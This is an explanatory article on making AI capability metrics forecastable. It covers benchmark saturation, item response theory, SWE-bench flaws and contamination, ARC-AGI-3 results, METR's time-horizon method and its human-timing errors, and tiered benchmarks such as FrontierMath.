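# Designing AI capability metrics that can be forecast

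## Why pass rates are hard to forecast

An AI capability metric is a number that represents how much an AI system can do. AI companies, governments and professional forecasters use these metrics to judge how capable AI is now and to estimate how capable it will be in a year or two. To be useful for forecasting, and not just for comparing today's models, a metric must remain informative about models that haven't been built yet.

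Most capability metrics come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators give to many AI models. The usual result is the pass rate, the share of tasks a model solves. Pass rates are easy to understand and track progress well at first. But once the best models approach 100%, their pass rates can barely rise, even if the models keep improving.

Scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law, rose quickly and then levelled off within about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores of successive OpenAI models: 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A straight line through the 2020 and 2023 scores crosses 100% in 2024.

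A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this usually takes one to three years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. They distinguish it from stagnation, in which the top models cluster together well below the maximum, for instance because they share a limitation that a later kind of model may overcome. Their index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error.

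By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, though the exact count should be treated with some caution. The index measures only clustering, so a stagnated benchmark can also score high. To keep very large test sets from dominating, the standard error also uses the square root of the number of tasks, not the number itself, so a benchmark of 500 tasks is treated as if it had about 22. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. Saturation was most consistently associated with greater age and a smaller test set. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to draw a conclusion.

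### From ability to score

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the flattening. Suppose that each model has an ability θ (theta) and each benchmark a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The logistic curve then gives the expected pass rate p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the tasks solves half of them. A model with much lower ability solves almost none and one with much higher ability solves almost all, with the pass rate rising along an S-shaped curve in between. Solving the equation for the gap between ability and difficulty gives θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the pass rate p. Unlike the pass rate, which stays between 0 and 1, the log-odds ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity.

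Now let ability rise by exactly one unit a year, starting two units below the difficulty of the benchmark.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Progress is steady in this example, but growth in the pass rate speeds up and then slows down. Extrapolating from years 1 to 3 gives a pass rate of 96% in year 4 and an impossible 119% in year 5.

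When the curve is used to estimate ability from a score, small errors near the top of the scale become large ones. If an evaluator records 99% when the true figure is 98%, the ability estimate rises by 0.7 units, which is more than eight months of progress in the example. Recording 51% instead of 50% raises it by 0.04 units, or about two weeks. Chance alone produces errors of this size. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with 100 tasks it is 5 points at a pass rate of 50% and only 1.4 points at 98%. The score looks more precise near the top, but in units of ability the standard error is 0.2 at 50% and 0.7 at 98%.

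The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Real benchmarks contain broken tasks, such as questions with a wrong answer in the key or programming problems whose tests reject correct solutions. Lee estimates that around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly cannot score much above 93%. A model at 90% therefore has about three points left to gain rather than ten. Multiple-choice benchmarks also have a floor, because random guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Converting scores back into ability requires estimating both limits, and near the ceiling, a small error in estimating it outweighs all other sources of error.

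### A benchmark as a sensor

One difficulty for a whole benchmark is a simplification, since its tasks differ. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from the study of human exams, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The common two-parameter version gives each question its own curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

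Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a test taker succeeds half the time. The slope a, also called "discrimination", sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example question with a slope of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a unit below the question's difficulty has a 23% chance of success, and a model half a unit above has a 77% chance. With a slope of 1, the chances would be 38% and 62%.

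A plain pass rate counts all questions equally, including those that nearly every model solves or nearly every model fails, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It therefore ignores large differences between questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies item response theory to eight benchmarks, treating safe responses as correct answers, and reports slopes that vary by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. Large human exams have large samples of test takers, but AI evaluators have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, so their estimates of a and b can be much less precise. The method also assumes that once ability is fixed, success on one question carries no information about success on another. Questions that draw on a shared second skill violate this assumption.

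Under the theory, a benchmark is like a sensor that measures precisely only within a limited range. A question carries information about ability in proportion to a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's slope and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. This is greatest when the model succeeds half the time, and at a pass rate of 98% the same question yields about a thirteenth as much. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions of equal difficulty, all with a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.06 units for a model at that level and 0.64 for a model six units above it. If the questions are instead spread evenly from six units below that level to six units above, the error is 0.11 in the middle and 0.15 at the upper edge. Spreading the questions widens the range the benchmark can measure well but reduces precision in the centre.

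Epoch AI fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its data show that benchmarks distinguish between models only over a narrow range of capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems by expert mathematicians. GSM8K scores could rise by at most eight percentage points after GPT-4, so the benchmark could measure little of the improvement between the two models.

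Forecasting also depends on the kind of scale a metric uses. An ordinal scale gives only rank, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is ten degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot. A ratio scale, such as hours or kilograms, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. As a measure of ability, the pass rate is ordinal. Log-odds form an interval scale if the logistic model is right, which the scores alone can't prove. The time horizon used by the evaluator METR expresses ability through the length of tasks in human working hours. Hours are a ratio scale for time, but that doesn't settle whether twice the hours means twice the ability.

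### The record since 2024

Humanity's Last Exam is the easy case to forecast because recent scores lie near the middle of the curve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents this set of expert-level academic questions as the final closed-ended benchmark of its kind with broad coverage. About three quarters of its text questions ask for an exact short answer, according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by language models, so guessing earns little. Lee gives 13.4% for the best model at release in early 2025 and 44.7% for the best in April 2026, a rise in log-odds from −1.9 to −0.2 in roughly 14 months. If the log-odds keep rising at that pace and the ceiling is 100%, the score will reach about 77% in April 2027; a straight line through the raw percentages gives about 72%. The choice of method hardly matters over one year in this part of the curve, but by April 2029 the straight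 line would exceed 100%.

SWE-bench Verified became a poor measure of progress as scores approached the top of its range. In its 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, a model has to write a code change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and used it to track skills that it forecasts under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 23, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many problems are flawed. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct solutions.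 The second is contamination, the presence of test material in training data. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

Progress over those six months may have been faster than it looked, because the audit found flaws in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model can pass them, the highest possible score is 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.35 units of log-odds when measured against a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 units, more than three times as much, against a ceiling of 83.6%. Neither figure is reliable, because contamination lets models score above the ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

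OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and retracted the advice later in 2026. Pass rates on the public part of that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so some of the faults must push scores up. Tests that check too little raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes, and human reviewers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

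ARC-AGI-3 shows why low scores are hard to forecast. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released it in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them solved it completely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a score that measures efficiency as well as completion. For each completed level, evaluators divide a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and square the result. Squaring keeps the scores of inefficient models low. A model that takes ten times the baseline number of actions earns 1% for the level, while at five times the baseline it earns 4%, and at two and a half times it earns 16%.

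When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's July 2026 newsletter essay, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, tested on September 3. In the spring, a forecaster had a handful of scores around half a percent and could not have predicted this rise from those scores alone.

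Part of the rise may reflect preparation for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and that the model improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. The test setting matters at least as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, where the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old context. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around a model) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Alberto had extended the line on the chart and expected saturation by the end of the year. It came within two months with OpenAI's memory features, but had not come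 by September with the standard harness. Because the score stops at 100%, it also doesn't reflect that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory features on, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average.

### Predicting scores from compute

Forecasters have tried to improve on extrapolating scores over time by predicting them from the causes of progress. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used model size and other details of each experiment to predict results on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, partly to test the claim that some abilities appear unpredictably as models grow. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI related scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in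 compute, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the mean score on a hard subset of BIG-bench and 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because scores on different tasks rise steeply at different levels of ability, so the average rises more gradually than the individual scores.

Curve fits of this kind do worst when every available model is still below the steep part of the curve. In that range, the logistic curve with a ceiling L is almost the same as L·e^(θ − b), so the data cannot separate the ceiling from the difficulty. A benchmark with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 50% that is 0.7 units easier produce nearly identical early scores but end up 50 points apart. Early scores are also noisy. A model with a true pass rate of 2% may easily solve one task out of 100, or three, and those two scores are 1.1 units apart, more than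 a year of progress in the worked example above. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), on the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, accordingly treats scores under 5% as mostly meaningless, and in May 2025 the best models scored 3.0%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder.

### What a forecaster asks of a metric

A forecastable metric first has to have enough range to separate today's best model from its successors several generations on, and from its predecessors, whose scores supply the trend to extend. That trend should be regular, ideally a straight line after a simple transformation such as a logarithm, and include enough models that a reader can tell a change of pace from an outlier. The unit should mean something outside the test. A policymaker learns little from "fifteen points more on Humanity's Last Exam" but can readily understand a task length in hours or a sum of money. The metric's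 error also has to be known, including both sampling noise and uncertainty about the highest achievable score.

Comparability across versions is the hardest property to keep. When designers fix broken tasks or change the harness, the new scores are more meaningful but no longer comparable with the old ones. If a record reaches 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and restarts at 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro, the two scores have no common scale unless someone runs the same models on both benchmarks.

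Pass rates fall short on most of these criteria but remain in use for good reasons. They are easy to compute, since an evaluator only has to run the tasks and count the successes. They are also transparent, since anyone can check which tasks a model failed if the tasks are public, without trusting a statistical fit. Forecast questions about pass rates are also easy to resolve. Anyone can look up the answer to "Will any model exceed 80% on this benchmark, with this harness, by December 31?" on that date. An ability estimate from item response theory can shift when new models enter the calculation, so a forecast question about it must specify which version of the estimate to use.

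## Measuring capability in human working time

Evaluators can avoid the pass rate's ceiling by reporting the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of the share it completes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, introduced the metric in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated it for models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes, or 3,300 times as long.

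The idea predates the measurements. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023 to rate an AI system by the span of time over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. On Ngo's scale, a "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) outperforms most knowledgeable people who have one working month (167 hours) for the same task. In 2020, reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had already linked the computation needed to train an AI system to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to perform.

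METR made the idea measurable but also narrowed it. Its definition covers software and research tasks and requires only that the model succeed half the time, whereas Ngo's covers most kinds of task and requires the system to beat people. A model with a one-month horizon in METR's sense may therefore not be a one-month AGI in Ngo's.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. The case for using time rests on this pattern, because working time is a rough substitute for the number of actions a task requires, which is harder to count. David Rein, a METR researcher, makes a similar point in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. Benchmark designers usually raise the difficulty by asking questions that fewer people can answer. Models do very well by that standard,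 even solving olympiad problems, but they struggle with ordinary chores that have many steps.

### Tasks from one second to thirty hours

The original set of 170 tasks combined three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
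| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended research problems in machine learning |

In one 56-minute HCAST task, the model must write a script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. In one RE-Bench problem, the model must restore the performance of a neural network after part of it has been scrambled. A program scores every attempt.

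METR wrote the very short tasks, SWAA, because the other two suites were too hard to measure older models. An early version of the analysis used only HCAST and RE-Bench and covered models from 2023 and 2024. Its error bars were very wide, and the growth rate changed by a factor of two when METR left out the 2023 models. Adding older models would not have helped without easier tasks, because GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 solved about 1%. On SWAA, GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. All the later models tested on SWAA scored at least 97%, so only the longer tasks separated them. Each suite covers a narrow range of difficulty, as an ordinary benchmark does. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that human working time serves as a common unit across these ranges, since no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude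 3.7 Sonnet.

To avoid choosing short tasks that happened to fit the trend, METR's staff wrote 71 of them before running any model, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. The scale is still weakest at the short end. There are few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, so horizons in that range are imprecise, and success rates jump at the boundaries between suites. Some SWAA questions are also multiple-choice, and the fitted curve doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and barely changes the overall results. METR also gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all the longer tasks without running it on them, because they did not fit into its short context.

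The 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists these as 157 tasks from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 short tasks. Long tasks remained scarce. According to METR (2025), most of the tasks used for the original estimates take contractors eight hours or less.

### Timing people

To measure how long each task takes humans, METR pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt it while being timed. It looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the task's field. Rein argues that timing random people would tell a reader little, because they would never do such work in practice. The baseliners for the original tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the models,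 recorded their screens, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. METR prefers the geometric mean because working times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. A few people take several times as long as the rest, and their times would dominate an ordinary average.

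METR handled two of the suites differently. For RE-Bench, it gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. A model has to reach the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR employees answered the questions in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each recording, which is too much error for a task that takes two seconds.

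Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a problem with basing a task's length only on people who can do it. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes perhaps a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, so the two tasks get the same length, even though far fewer people can solve the equation and it seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out because other benchmarks already measure it. As a result, the horizon can miss real progress, such as when a model learns a difficult field without getting better at long tasks.

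### From attempts to a horizon

Each model then attempts the same tasks, typically eight times per task, using a harness that lets it run commands and see the results. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the model must meet the same target as the human baseliners to pass.

A logistic regression, fitted separately for each model, relates success to task length:

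ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task becomes twice as long, and α is the log-odds at a length of one unit, for instance one minute. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is h = 2^(α/β). Substituting h into the equation gives an equivalent form:

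ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·(log₂(h) − log₂(t))

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the same procedure more generally, as estimating how a model's success rate depends on human time and then inverting that function to find the time at which the success rate equals the chosen probability.

The equation closely resembles item response theory, with log₂(h) as the model's ability and log₂(t) as the task's difficulty. Ordinary item response theory infers difficulty from the models' own results, whereas METR sets it in advance from the human times. The slope also varies by model rather than by task. These differences simplify forecasting because each horizon depends only on that model's attempts and does not change when newer models enter the data. However, the method wrongly treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard for models.

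HCAST contains families of related tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. All models face the same tasks, so a draw with easy tasks raises all their horizons. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth of the horizon than in its value for any particular model.

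Measuring capability in human working time requires that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On the original tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. The link can be weak on other benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and excluded any where more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. Questions about videos fail this test if video length is used as the measure of working time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability.

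Many developers publish only a total score for each benchmark, which is not enough to determine both h and β. In these cases, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. Errors are larger when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

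### What the thresholds mean

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of ln(4), which is 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31, the number of times the task length has to halve. Sixty minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes. The same calculation for other probabilities gives the following lengths.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
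|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 4.7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds |

A model with a 60-minute horizon therefore fails one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes and completes one in five that take five hours, so it cannot be relied on for every task that takes a person up to an hour. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, finding 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. These figures do not show whether success half the time is useful in practice.

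Horizons at high success thresholds depend heavily on the slope. If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, a slope of 0.8 gives a 99% horizon of 67 seconds, while a slope of 0.4 gives just over one second. Kwa and colleagues decline to report horizons at 95% or above, which would also require very large sets of almost error-free tasks.

The shape of the curve also affects the horizon. If a model ran a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work, its success rate would decline exponentially with task length. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not 12. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The model rankings were nearly the same with either curve, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats horizons as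 benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the choice of human baseline and task family.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. In a note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its upper and lower ends separately. If the model in the example improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon might rise to 90 minutes while the slope falls to 0.45. The 80% horizon then drops from 12 minutes to 11, although the model has not become worse at any task. METR originally computed the 80% horizon as a robustness check and calls it something of an afterthought.

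A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the effect of such changes is unclear but thinks they are relatively unlikely to move results outside its confidence intervals. This disagreement matters less for estimates of growth, because the reanalysis finds that the correction lowers the whole series and changes forecast dates by at most about a year.

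A horizon of 60 minutes describes the difficulty of the tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. The model may take two minutes or three hours to finish such a task, and the calculation doesn't include that time. It doesn't include cost either, though more than 80% of the successful runs in METR's original data cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. An infinite horizon would also be less impressive than it sounds, because it would require only that a system have at least a 50% chance of completing every task that human experts can complete, however long.

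### Errors in the human times

The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, but some lengths are guesses and the others come from a handful of people. Of the 169 tasks that Kwa and colleagues counted, 21 had no successful baseline, and METR's later study of other domains puts the number at around 24 of 170. METR's researchers estimated the times for these tasks from informal trial runs and similar tasks. Rein recalls that one of them was probably a task to break a modified version of an old cryptographic function. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that tasks with baselines typically had about four attempts each.

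The choice of people to time can affect the measured time far more than the small number of attempts does. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's code repositories to the staff who maintain it and to outside contractors like those used to time the benchmark tasks. On the four problems that both groups attempted, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113, which was 5 to 18 times as long. One of the contractors' solutions was still too poor to accept. One problem required writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer took under five minutes and a contractor took 93, and the models failed in all 30 runs.

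The models' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer, not an employee who knows the project. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times were the same everywhere, a 60-minute horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. The ratio is probably smaller on the benchmark itself, since METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge. Four problems from one repository are also weak evidence for a general ratio.

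In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR bases its results on an extremely small and biased sample of its peers. The sample is small and selective. Most baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues think they are more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the recorded times. But their unfamiliarity with the tasks lengthens them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a horizon in hours can't be read as the time a typical employee would need.

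Another bias comes from leaving out failures. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded, and only successes count towards the length of an HCAST task. If the slower people tend to give up, the remaining times are too short, which makes the models' horizons too short as well. The effect should be strongest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. METR left out failures because some people lacked the right expertise or grew bored, and the payment scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to another task. Rein mentions survival analysis, a method common in medical research, as an alternative. It would treat a failure after three hours as evidence that success takes longer than three hours, but it needs more attempts per task than METR has.

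For some other benchmarks, METR corrects for human failures by dividing the human time by the human success rate. People solved 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, so METR multiplied the human time for every task by 1.38. It does not apply this correction to its own suite, because it believes many of the human failures there had causes that do not apply to models.

The failures also make it difficult to say when a model matches people. The baseliners' own 50% horizon was only around 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the human success curve and measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the baseliners. This measure doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But if people failed because of the way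 METR paid them, the human curve is too low and models appear to overtake it too early. The point where the model and human curves cross is also unstable, because a small improvement in the model moves it a long way when the curves are almost parallel.

#### How timing errors affect growth

Errors in recorded task times distort a forecast's growth rate when they vary with task length. If every recorded time is twice the correct value, every horizon is also doubled, but the growth rate stays the same because the logarithms all shift by the same amount. If only the short tasks' times are wrong, the horizons of weak models shift while those of strong models do not, so the growth rate changes.

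Kwa and colleagues ran into the second problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. They had no measured times for its problems, so they used annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. They assumed that problems rated at under 15 minutes took 3.9 minutes, but contractors who tried four of them took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. Two problems rated at one to four hours took two to three hours, as expected. Underestimating the times for the short problems made weak models look much weaker than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. As a result, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's tasks.

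METR's own times may contain a milder error in the other direction. Its staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so it makes weaker models look more capable than they are and growth look slower than it is.

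*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. It accounts for failed attempts, the small number of people per task, and the tasks whose length METR had to estimate. The analysis was posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong on November 29 and has had no formal peer review. Its code is public, and AI wrote nearly all of it.

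Random errors had little effect. Including them widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%, which is plausible because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. An error in the same direction on every task is more serious. If it is as large as the typical difference between people, it moves the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 60 minutes could really be anywhere from 26 to 138 minutes. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn 60 minutes into 77 to 88 minutes. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

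*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. It distinguishes two kinds of random error in the recorded task times. In classical error, the recorded time varies around the true one, for instance because the few people who tried the task happened to be slow. In Berkson error, the true time varies around the recorded one, as when an evaluator assigns the same round figure to a group of tasks. Only classical error distorts the paper's estimate, by 5.8% or 10.9% depending on the size of the errors.

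ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might alter the doubling time. METR tries to match people to tasks, so stronger baseliners may have received the harder ones. The recorded times for long, hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks. If tasks that really differ in length by a factor of 10 differed by a factor of only 6.3 in the records, and this held along the whole scale, the measured doubling time would be 25% too long and models would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR which baseliner attempted which task, which is the data needed to check for this bias.

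## Building expert problem sets in tiers of difficulty

Benchmark designers can also rank tasks by how hard experts judge them to be, without timing anyone. In a tiered benchmark, experts write new problems, sort them into levels of difficulty, and keep them unpublished so that the answers don't enter training data. As models come close to solving everything on one level, the next level should begin to show differences between them.

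Tiering works only if the levels are far enough apart. If two tiers are four units apart on the ability scale of the logistic curve, a model that solves 50% of the lower tier solves 2% of the upper one, and a model that solves 98% of the lower tier solves 50% of the upper one. If the tiers are only one unit apart, a model that solves 98% of the lower tier already solves 95% of the upper one, so both saturate almost together.

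### How FrontierMath is built

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a tiered set of several hundred mathematics problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad problem writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Expert reviewers checked each problem for errors and ambiguities and assessed its difficulty rating.

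The original problems fall into three tiers, which Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes as roughly undergraduate (20% of the problems), graduate (40%) and research level (40%). In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 harder problems. It had invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium and asked each to bring a problem that tests a technique from their own research. The project's participants believe that no single mathematician could solve all 50, according to Research in Poland (2025).

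These definitions are loose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses "research-level" only for Tier 4 and describes the top of the lower tiers as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. An earlier version also split the problems differently across the three tiers, at 25%, 50% and 25%.

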